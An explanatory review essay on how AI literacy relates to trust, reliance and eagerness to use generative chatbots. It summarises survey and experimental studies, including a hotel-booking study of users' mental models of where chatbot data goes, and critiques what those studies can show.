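# How AI Literacy Affects Trust and Distrust in Generative AI

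## What AI literacy, trust and reliance mean

AI literacy is knowledge of how artificial intelligence systems work and fail, and the skill to use and judge them. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, researchers in education, psychology and computer science have asked whether people with more of this knowledge trust chatbots differently, and whether teaching it helps people accept good answers and reject bad ones. A course can increase knowledge without changing trust, or reduce trust without making anyone better at spotting wrong answers, so researchers need to measure knowledge, trust and decisions separately before they can say what a course changed.

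### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 92%, "Sydney" 5% and thousands of other tokens the remaining 3% (invented figures). The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

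The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next token across enormous amounts of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numerical settings to make the actual next token slightly more probable each time. A model that learns to predict well also learns grammar, style and many facts. But the procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Well-known facts appear so often in the text that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. For an obscure court case, the training text may supply little more than the general format of a citation, and the model fills in that format with plausible details that may be wrong.

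At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it. In the classic method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that pass a computer's check. Tuning makes chatbots far more useful and often more accurate. But a rater who cannot check a claim has to judge it by how it is written, so the same process rewards clear, confident prose whether or not it is true. Many current chatbots also search the web or work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, which removes many errors but does little to make the remaining ones easier to spot.

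A chatbot's mistakes are hard to see because it presents fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) traces hallucinations, or plausible but false output, to the way models optimise for probable sequences of tokens. People who are guessing often hesitate or phrase things clumsily, and listeners learn to notice. Readers who rely on the same cues with a chatbot will mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. In experiments that Ryser and colleagues review, people found fluent, well-structured output more trustworthy whether or not it was true, and they tended to trust answers with references even when the references were made up.

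### AI literacy, tested and self-rated

The most familiar definition of AI literacy predates ChatGPT and comes from Long and Magerko (2020). For *What is AI Literacy?*, they reviewed 150 documents, from textbooks and course outlines to opinion polls, to learn what experts think non-technical people should know and what misconceptions those people start with. They define AI literacy as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool in daily life and work. They list 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. Users need to tell the problems AI handles well from those it handles badly, and to recognise that computers often learn from data, including the user's own, but they do not need to be able to write code. For chatbots, recognising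 that computers learn from data includes understanding the data flow, which is the path a user's information takes between the chatbot, its maker and any connected service, and therefore what the companies keep and use.

In *Conceptualizing AI literacy*, Ng, Leung and colleagues (2021) built a shorter framework from 30 published articles, with four aspects: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating, and ethical issues. Both frameworks are based on literature reviews. Long and Magerko suggest that accurate knowledge of what AI can do helps people decide when to trust it, but this was only a reasonable hypothesis at the time.

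Governments have acted on the hypothesis anyway. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), gives the aims of AI literacy as getting the greatest benefit from AI while protecting fundamental rights, health and safety, and enabling democratic control. Article 4 originally required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 instead requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Guidance from the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, confirms that they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

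The Act does not prescribe a test of literacy, and researchers measure it in different ways. Some measure objective literacy, using questions with right answers, such as whether a chatbot looks up each reply in a database of checked facts (it does not). Others measure self-rated literacy, asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I understand how chatbots work". The two measures can give very different results for the same person. Long and Magerko note that many people say they know little about AI but still form folk theories about how a particular system works. Such a theory is a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system operates, and it may be wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and thinks it works like a search engine could rate their own understanding at 6 out of 7 and still get the database question wrong. A good lesson could raise students' test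 scores but lower their self-ratings if they discover how much they had misunderstood.

There is also a statistical reason to keep them apart. People usually rate their own AI literacy and their trust in AI on similar scales in the same sitting. Someone who is enthusiastic about technology, or who tends to choose high ratings, will score high on both. The resulting correlation will look like evidence that literacy produces trust, even if knowledge played no part.

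### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) set out the vocabulary that most later work on AI has borrowed. In one of its cases, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In another, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

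Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Researchers who study chatbots usually treat trust as a willingness to depend on the system and measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output in a particular case. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on. People may also rely on output they don't trust, as when a student with ten minutes left before a deadline pastes in an answer she doubts.

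So a fall in questionnaire trust is weak evidence that anyone will behave differently. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of the 187 LLM users said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, and 31% described a significant loss. One respondent reported trusting the chatbot completely when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. A single rating of "trust in ChatGPT" would blur that distinction. (These are people's own accounts, from a sample the researchers recruited largely through a university and LinkedIn.)

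*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people carried out everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, with an LLM agent, a program that draws up a plan and then executes it with other software. Letting users intervene helped them repair imperfect plans and execution errors, though in some tasks it made the plans worse. Intervening did not, however, bring their trust into line with whether the result was correct. The researchers suspect that plausible but faulty plans misled people.

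Calibrated trust matches how dependable a system is for the task at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. They call trust above the line overtrust, or unwarranted trust, and trust below it distrust. "Unwarranted distrust" is a clearer name for the second, since it is sensible to distrust an undependable system. They add that trust can be too coarse. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for how far it attaches to particular functions. For example, a person who rates their trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7 for translating a letter, counting objects in a photograph and citing case law might be about right on average but wrong about each task.

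In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) make a theoretical case for teaching people about AI. They argue that people can calibrate their trust only if they have a reasonably accurate mental model of what the system can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. People without one fall back on prior attitudes and surface cues. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that an accurate mental model is necessary for calibration, and people who have one may still judge individual answers badly.

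### Sorting decisions into four kinds

An experimenter testing how well people judge AI answers must show them both right and wrong answers, and know which are which. Each decision then has one of four outcomes: the person accepts a right answer, accepts a wrong one, rejects a right one, or rejects a wrong one.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
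| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues also count inappropriate delegation as over-reliance. Such delegation matters for advice and companionship but is harder to score. Discernment is the difference between how often a person accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

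Suppose three groups each judge 100 right and 100 wrong chatbot answers. The first has had no lesson, the second has heard a lecture on how often chatbots fail, and the third has practised checking claims. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lesson | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0.84 | −0.42 |
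| Lecture on failures | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Practice in checking | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 1.68 | 0 |

The lecture cut over-reliance from 50% to 20%, but it also cut acceptance of right answers by 30 points. People became more suspicious of all the answers and no better at telling right from wrong, so they made 130 good decisions out of 200 both before and after the lecture. The practice group made 160. An experiment that showed people only wrong answers would have found the same improvement in both taught groups.

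The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems like that of a radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft. Imagine that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how correct it seems. Right answers leave stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, like two bell curves whose centres lie some distance apart. The reader accepts any answer whose impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. The response threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

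d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers the person accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. For the untaught group, d′ = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c = −½ × 0.84 = −0.42. The value of c is negative for a lenient reader and positive for a strict one. The lecture changed the threshold, c, but not sensitivity, d′.

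Simple discernment and d′ usually give similar results, but they can differ. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has the same 30-point gap as someone who accepts 75% and 45%, yet d′ is 1.03 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The d′ formula assumes that people's impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true, so it helps to look at both measures and the raw acceptance rates.

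### Mediation and moderation

Mediation means that one thing affects another by way of a third. For example, a lesson might raise scores on a knowledge test by 2 points, and each extra point might lower trust by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The lesson would then lower trust by 0.6 points through its effect on knowledge. Experimenters can randomly assign the lesson but not how much each student learns from it, so evidence that knowledge changes trust is nearly always weaker than evidence that the lesson changes knowledge.

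Moderation means that an effect differs in size or direction between kinds of people or situations. For example, a lesson might lower trust among beginners but not change it among professional programmers, who already knew its content.

### What counts as warranted trust keeps moving

Calibration depends on both the user's trust and the system's reliability, and the system's reliability changes every few months. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that look trivial to a person, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, how often a model would answer a whole family correctly on all sixteen tries, four at each variant, those five models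 averaged 86%.

If failures occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will handle a slightly different request, and asking again will not expose every error. The wording of an answer also gives users limited help in spotting errors. An AI judge found hedging in only 19% of the failed cases it labelled, and a second judge found it in 13%. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct responses, so nobody can tell from their data whether hedging is a warning sign.

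They had deliberately kept questions that at least one older model got wrong, so these are not error rates for everyday use, but they can be used to compare newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right on all sixteen tries for 50% of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, for 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92%. A user whose trust matched the older model's reliability, and who never revised that trust, would trust the newer one too little.

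Dependability also varies by task, and people misjudge which tasks models do well. The categories of question that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. Logical deduction gave people the most trouble and the models almost none, while counting objects in a picture was easy for people and hard for the models. Lessons about what AI can do also go out of date. In 2020 Long and Magerko wrote that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity or the transfer of knowledge, but a teacher who repeated that today would need to add many exceptions.

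Suspicion becomes less useful as a chatbot becomes more accurate. Consider the invented lecture again. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the lecture leads people to reject 150 more wrong answers and 150 more right ones. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and the acceptance rates are the same, the lecture leads them to reject 15 more wrong answers and 285 more right ones, or 19 right answers lost for each wrong one avoided. That trade-off may still be reasonable when the wrong answer is a drug dose, but it is hard to defend for a recipe.

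## Why people who know less about AI are often keener to use it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people with lower AI literacy were generally keener to use AI, although in the last study they also found tasks for which the link reverses. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 301 people online, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would be keener to use it. All 36 senior executives they asked at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

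Researchers call this keenness receptivity, meaning a person's inclination to use AI. Receptivity differs from trust, and treating the two as the same makes the research look more contradictory than it is.

### The link in seven studies

The first study, by Tully and colleagues, compares 27 countries. They measured literacy with a "talent" score from the media company Tortoise, which combines the number of people with AI job titles, programming activity and AI coursework. They measured receptivity with a late-2021 Ipsos poll, in which people said whether they agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. Where one country had twice the talent score of another, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower on average. The gap shrank to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, schooling and income. This is weak evidence about individuals,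 because the talent score mostly reflects specialists, and a country can have many machine-learning engineers and a public that knows very little about AI.

In the other six studies the researchers gave people multiple-choice tests. They wrote one themselves, with 25 questions on where algorithms are in use, how they work, good practice and regulation. For the other they had Claude and ChatGPT write questions on each of Long and Magerko's 17 competencies, and kept one question for each. Five of these studies are easy to compare:

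| Study | Participants | Questions in test | What counted as receptivity | Change per extra right answer | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults (representative sample) | 25 | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
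| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 | Agreement with four statements from the Ipsos poll (1–7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |

The correlations, calculated from the published t statistics, consistently link lower AI literacy with greater receptivity, but they are modest. Literacy accounts for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in the fourth study, where the link is strongest, and about 0.5% in the fifth. The students' scale ran from not using the chatbot at all to handing in its work unedited, and ten more correct answers on the literacy test were associated with a score half a point lower.

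### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to awe. When AI does something that seems to need a human quality, such as predicting which jokes people will find funny, someone who can't see how software could do that supposes that it must have something like a sense of humour. The performance then seems magical, and the awe it inspires makes the person want to use AI. Someone who knows that a program can find patterns in jokes and people's ratings of them doesn't make that assumption, so the performance doesn't seem magical or inspire the same awe.

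To test the chain, the researchers asked participants in the fourth study to rate statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower literacy agreed more. The researchers then estimated the indirect path by multiplying the slope from literacy to magic by the slope from magic to receptivity with literacy held constant. Repeating the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data gave a range of −0.03 to −0.01 per right answer. The whole link between literacy and receptivity was −0.10, so seeing AI as magical seems to account for roughly a tenth to a third of it.

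The fifth study also measured awe, using statements about goosebumps and feeling one's jaw drop. The indirect link from literacy to receptivity, through seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe, was between −0.05 and −0.02. That was enough to account for most or all of the overall link, but the overall link was tiny, at −0.04. In both studies, people rated magic and receptivity in the same sitting, so someone who already loves AI may call it magical for that reason.

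Changing the task is a better test of the explanation. If it is right, the link should weaken when a task doesn't seem to need human qualities, and in the sixth study it did. For the seventh, the researchers randomly gave 1,006 members of a consumer panel one of two lists of ten tasks from the same fields. One list included writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet, and the other included checking facts and sources for a news outlet. On the first list, the preference for AI was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra right answer on the literacy test. On the second, it was 0.08 points higher.

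This is the most persuasive result in the paper, but it can be explained without assuming that people see AI as magical. People who know more about AI may simply distinguish more sharply between jobs that suit it and jobs that don't, which Lee and See would call finer resolution, and that would produce the same reversal.

Carelessness is another possible explanation. People who click at random will do badly on the literacy test and give middling ratings to everything. They will look keener on AI than attentive people for tasks that attentive people mostly want a human to do, such as writing an editorial, and more reluctant for tasks that attentive people mostly want software to do, such as checking facts. Tully and colleagues used attention checks to screen people in the online studies, and the student result held with or without the 42% who failed theirs, so I doubt carelessness fully explains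 the link between low literacy and keenness, but it could exaggerate it.

### Keenness without confidence

In the fifth study, people with lower AI literacy thought AI less capable of jobs such as composing a song or driving a car, and they were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. Overrating AI therefore doesn't seem to explain why they were more receptive to it. Adjusting for both beliefs made the link between low literacy and receptivity stronger. In follow-ups to the sixth study, people with lower literacy also thought it less ethical to use AI for the 26 tasks, and didn't think AI was more capable of doing them.

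So these results don't show that people who know less about AI trust its accuracy more. A person can be eager to see a chatbot write a love poem and still expect the poem to be bad. None of the seven studies had people accept or reject particular answers, so the results don't show who over-relies on chatbots. The measures overlap with trust only in one of the four Ipsos statements, which is about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies. Agreement with that statement, taken on its own, was also higher in countries with lower talent scores, but people can trust a company without believing what its chatbot says.

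*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) likewise treats trust in AI, approval of its use and a favourable view of it as separate things.

### Studies that measured trust

When researchers ask about trust itself, people with higher literacy often report more of it. In *Evaluating Generative AI Incidents*, Kox and Beretta (2024) measured 139 people's trust in chatbots before and after giving them five short descriptions of incidents involving generative AI. People with higher literacy used and trusted chatbots more. Trust fell after the descriptions, but the study found no link between literacy and the size of the fall. If knowledge helped people put bad news about AI in proportion, we would expect some difference, though a sample of 139 could easily miss a small one.

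The largest survey found a weak relationship in the same direction. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and fitted a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. AI literacy had a coefficient of 0.11, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.62 for confidence in laws and in the institutions that develop and use AI. In this model, people's views of their government and technology companies predict their trust in AI better than their knowledge of AI does.

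*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, found a far stronger link. After adjustment for age, education and other background factors, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust rated their own AI literacy 0.69 standard deviations higher, but their frequency of AI use was only 0.31 standard deviations higher.

Findings on AI literacy and trust are mixed. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 UK students and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while students who reported a better understanding of how language models work trusted it less. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.10 between literacy and trust among Chinese middle-school pupils, which was not statistically significant.

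Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, offer a reason why a single literacy score may hide how literacy relates to trust. They surveyed 514 Danes in 2024 about generative AI and science information, including questions that tested their knowledge. Only 40% knew that these systems generate text by predicting the next word, while 76% knew that the output isn't always true. The researchers then looked for pairs of answers that remained related after controlling for the other 27 variables in their model.

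People who considered generative AI reliable were much more likely to believe, wrongly, that it draws only on trustworthy sources. But people who found it welcoming were more likely to know that it takes the earlier conversation into account. These relationships between trust and knowledge run in opposite directions, so they could cancel out if the questions were combined into one score. The question about sources also barely distinguishes knowledge from trust, since anyone who thinks the answers are reliable will probably assume that the sources are good.

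In *AI literacy and trust*, Pan, Moore and colleagues (2025) studied this question among 116 undergraduates in 23 project teams that collaborated with generative AI. Teams are a useful setting because people often encounter a chatbot's output through a colleague. But teammates influence one another, so the students provide less independent evidence than 116 strangers would.

These trust ratings don't measure whether people make better decisions. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this, using an online programming experiment in which the AI sometimes gave bad advice. AI-literate participants took less of the AI's advice, whether or not it was bad. The difference was largest for bad advice, which suggests some skill in telling good advice from bad, but some of their caution was wasted on advice that wasn't bad.

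### Tested and self-rated knowledge

The findings differ partly because some studies test people's AI literacy and others ask people to rate their own. Tully and colleagues used tests and found that people with lower scores tended to be more receptive to AI. The Chinese survey used self-ratings. Gillespie and colleagues mostly did too, combining how well people feel they understand AI, how well they think they can use it and whether they have had training with a small factual component about which common technologies use AI. Kox and Beretta may also have used self-ratings. Beretta's related thesis, *The impact of AI literacy on the emotional reaction to AI mistakes*, measured literacy in 185 people with the Meta AI Literacy Scale, on which people rate their own abilities.

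In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers 15 items for rating their own AI literacy and 25 multiple-choice questions testing it, both based on the same framework. One question asked which classroom task called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Self-ratings and test scores correlated only weakly. Some groups of teachers overestimated their AI literacy, others underestimated it, and others were about right.

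In the data that Tully and colleagues used, less developed countries were more receptive to AI and had lower AI talent scores. Gillespie and colleagues also found more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones (57% against 39%), but people in emerging economies reported more knowledge of AI (64% against 46%). Poorer countries were more enthusiastic in both datasets. Whether they knew less or more about AI depends on whether one counts specialists or asks people to rate themselves.

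Still, the type of measure can't explain everything, because Bouyzourn and Birch used self-ratings and found a negative link. This may be because they asked about how language models work, whereas many literacy scales also ask how well people can use AI. People who get good results from a chatbot will tend to rate both their own skill and the chatbot highly. The studies also differ in outcome, since Tully and colleagues measured receptivity and most of the others measured trust. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same people's AI literacy, ask them to rate it themselves, and measure both their receptivity and their trust.

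### What the correlations leave open

A correlation between literacy and trust could arise because trust leads to use and use builds knowledge. People who like chatbots spend time with them, read about them and sign up for courses. Agergaard and colleagues' survey is part of a seven-country project, and they report an earlier analysis of that project. In it, people who searched for science information with generative AI trusted it more, had higher AI literacy and were more aware of its limitations, but any of these could have come first.

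In the third study by Tully and colleagues, heavy users had more chances to learn about AI, which should have raised their literacy scores, but they still scored lower. In the Danish data, experience with chatbots had no direct link to either trust or literacy. However, the criterion used to choose the Danish model penalises every additional link, so it may have excluded weak ones.

Age, income and education also complicate the link between AI literacy and trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with AI training were almost twice as likely to trust AI as people without it. But 70% of high earners had such training, compared with 18% of low earners, and younger people and graduates also reported both more knowledge and more trust. Trained and untrained people therefore also differ in income and age, which may explain part of the gap in trust.

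Tully and colleagues handled this better. Their results held when they adjusted for the demographic details they had and, in the third study, also for general knowledge, which correlated with AI literacy at 0.51. But they only measured literacy and didn't try to change it, because they thought it was hard to change in a short time. People who already know how AI works may differ in many ways from people who have just had a lesson on it.

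The link may also be fading. The Ipsos poll predates ChatGPT, and the students in the second study saw a sample from an early version. A machine that could write a passable poem seemed more surprising then than it does in 2026. Tully and colleagues expect that better AI and changing norms could alter the relationship.

### Selling the magic

Tully and colleagues caution companies that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. They suggest that firms try to attract customers with lower literacy, promote an "aura of magic" and emphasise how a product emulates human characteristics. For customers with higher literacy, they recommend emphasising tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. They add that firms should design products with the welfare of low-literacy customers in mind and not exploit them.

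That condition is hard to meet while following the rest of the advice. The American Marketing Association's *Those who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it* (2025), a summary with discussion questions, warns that describing AI as magical may lead consumers to overestimate it, and asks where marketers should draw the line. A firm that markets its product as magical has a commercial reason not to explain how it works or fails, and the customers it attracts may be the least able to notice a mistake. In an experiment on health chatbots, low-literacy users also reported higher trust.

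Lower receptivity isn't necessarily bad for the customer. Someone who stops using a chatbot for a job counts as less receptive, whether they are better off because it did the job badly or worse off because it did the job well. For products that check sources or analyse data, a plain explanation of the AI might not hurt sales and could even help them, because people with higher literacy were keener to use AI for tasks like these.

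## A hotel-booking study of where people think their data go

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 adults in the United States go through the steps of booking a New York hotel room with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, then sketch where they thought their details went. The sketches show where people think information such as a card number goes after they type it into a chatbot, which a literacy score can't show. Nearly all the participants had privacy concerns about Gemini and most had none about ChatGPT, but they did not understand ChatGPT any better.

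Other researchers had interviewed users in 2023 about what happens inside ChatGPT, but Wang and colleagues looked at the services that chatbots connect to. Gemini searched for rooms with Google Hotels, which they call first-party because Google owns both. ChatGPT used a plugin, an add-on that connects a chatbot to another service, from the travel site Expedia, and they call this arrangement third-party.

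### Booking a room and drawing the path

The participants were 18 to 62 years old and had all used chatbots before, mostly to edit documents, find information or get ideas. Five worked in IT or software. Each person tried both chatbots in random order. The researchers supplied the prompts because people's own wording had produced inconsistent responses in pilot sessions.

The researchers gave participants a lab account and fake personal information to use, stopped them just before they submitted the booking, and showed them a screenshot of a successful booking in Gemini instead. Participants then thought aloud as they drew the companies and systems involved and how their data moved between them, and said which parts of the drawing worried them.

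From the drawings and transcripts, Wang and colleagues identified four mental models, which differ in the role people gave the chatbot:

| Mental model | Path of the data | Does trust in the parent company carry over to the chatbot? | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key player | User → chatbot → parent company | No | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User → chatbot → parent company → booking service | Yes, though people see the two as separate | 4 | 0 |
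| Representation | User → chatbot and parent company as one → booking service, if any | Yes, because people see them as the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | User → chatbot → booking service | The parent company isn't in the picture | 9 | 21 |

In the key player model, Gemini handles most of the process, collecting the traveller's details, exchanging information with Google and completing the booking. One man who worked in IT thought Google had stricter rules than Gemini for handling personal information, and he was confident in Google but not in its chatbot. He drew a box with a question mark to represent anywhere else the data went.

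People with the medium model saw Gemini as an interface to Google. A university employee thought that Gemini couldn't deal with hotels itself and had to pass her choice to Google, which could. She thought the riskiest step was giving a chatbot her card number, but she felt safe overall because she trusted Google.

In the representation model, people see Gemini as Google itself, so their distrust of the company carries over as easily as their trust. A student said he wouldn't give Gemini his payment details because of Google's privacy problems. A healthcare worker said she probably wouldn't be very concerned about sharing hers because she already knew the company.

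In the agent model, the chatbot sends the request to a booking service and returns the result without involving the parent company. An IT manager described his details going from Gemini to Google Hotels, then to a payment processor and back. For ChatGPT, all 21 people described this kind of path, with Expedia as the booking service.

In Wang and colleagues' account, a person's mental model determines whether their opinion of the parent company affects their trust in the chatbot, but doesn't determine that trust directly. The mental model would therefore be a moderator. A scandal at Google should damage trust in Gemini more among people who think the two are the same than among people who think Gemini is separate.

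### Concern about Gemini, little about ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues list each participant's model and whether that person had privacy concerns. Grouping people by the model they held for Gemini gives these totals:

| Model held for Gemini | People | Concerned about Gemini | Concerned about ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key player | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Representation | 4 | 4 | 1 |
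| Agent | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| All | 21 | 20 | 5 |

Twenty of the 21 people had concerns about Gemini, and 16 had no concerns about ChatGPT. Elsewhere in the paper, the count for Gemini is 14 of 15, with no explanation for the missing six people. The proportions are close (95% and 93%), so the discrepancy barely affects the comparison, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Sixteen people were concerned only about Gemini and one, a software developer, only about ChatGPT. If each of those 17 people had been equally likely to choose either system, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 3,600 times.

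Wang and colleagues describe the lower concern about ChatGPT as higher trust. The two are related, but people can worry about a service and still be willing to depend on it. The study counts both the university employee and the healthcare worker as concerned about Gemini, though the first felt safe with Google and the second was fairly relaxed about paying through Gemini. The concerns were about privacy, and no one had to judge whether the chatbots' hotel information was correct, so the study did not measure over-reliance or discernment.

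### A familiar logo

The result surprised Wang and colleagues, because privacy researchers usually find that people are more comfortable with first-party services. Most participants didn't know how either system worked and looked for clues, and the researchers think the result came from what people could see. ChatGPT displayed Expedia's logo, so people could tell that another company, one they knew, was doing the search. The university employee drew her details going from ChatGPT to Expedia and then to the hotel, and had no concerns about Expedia.

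Gemini also displayed a Google Hotels logo, but most people didn't notice it or saw it as just another part of Google. Because everything was under one name, they couldn't tell where one service ended and the next began. The IT worker who drew the question mark said he knew what happened when he accepted cookies on a website, but with Gemini his information was "going in the black box".

Wang and colleagues judge all four models to be incomplete or inaccurate, since several companies may hold the data at different stages. The agent model is easy to picture, but it omits OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT and receives what people type into it. All 21 participants described a path without OpenAI, even though the interviewer had told them that OpenAI developed ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also the chatbot they worried about least.

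Greater trust in ChatGPT therefore didn't come from better understanding. Participants seem to have relied on surface cues, as Haritz and colleagues expect of people without an accurate mental model, though here the cue was a logo rather than fluent prose. An accurate diagram of the ChatGPT booking would have added a company to every participant's picture of where their data went, and might well have made some of them more concerned.

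Some people also had an incomplete idea of where Gemini would send their data. One participant, another IT worker, imagined that Google Hotels would receive his card details but didn't mention them going any further. Google explains in its current hotel-booking instructions that it passes reservation and payment details to the hotel or travel agency selling the room, which then charges the card.

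Wang and colleagues recommend that chatbots show users how their data flow, and that regulators require companies to disclose who is involved. Both measures could improve people's understanding. They also suggest studying how to use third parties to gain users' trust. That aim is more doubtful, because a well-known logo could make people more comfortable without changing how companies handle their data.

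### Do the mental models explain the difference?

Of the nine people who held the agent model for both chatbots, eight were concerned about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. If the model were responsible for the difference in concern, they should have felt much the same about both services.

Six of those nine people (67%) were concerned only about Gemini, compared with ten of the 12 (83%) who pictured the two services differently. If two more people in the smaller group had shared that concern, its percentage would have been the higher one, so there is no good evidence that a change of mental model made the difference.

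Wang and colleagues could reply that "agent" is too broad a label. Data that a chatbot passes to Google Hotels stay within Google, while data passed to Expedia don't, and people may care about that. This is plausible, but it explains the result by what people thought of the company receiving their data rather than by how clearly they could picture the data's path.

The paper also describes people's understanding of Gemini as more complicated, but disagreement among the 21 people doesn't show that any of them had a complicated idea of it. As a group they disagreed more, with four models rather than one. But each person held only one model of Gemini, and the agent model has as many parties as the key player model.

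Google's reputation is the most obvious alternative explanation. Participants came to the interview with long-held opinions about Google, including that it stores people's data to sell them things. Few had similar complaints about Expedia. The study had only one service of each kind, so "first-party" always meant Google and "third-party" always meant ChatGPT with Expedia. Interviewing more people about the same two services wouldn't separate the effect of ownership from the effect of the brands.

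The bookings also ended differently. Gemini appeared to complete the reservation itself, while ChatGPT couldn't and gave people a link to finish on Expedia. Wang and colleagues write that both chatbots asked for names and card details when prompted to book. But they also report that six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for sensitive information. All six were among the 16 who had no concerns about ChatGPT. If it did ask these six for less, it was reasonable for them to worry less, whatever they believed about where their data went.

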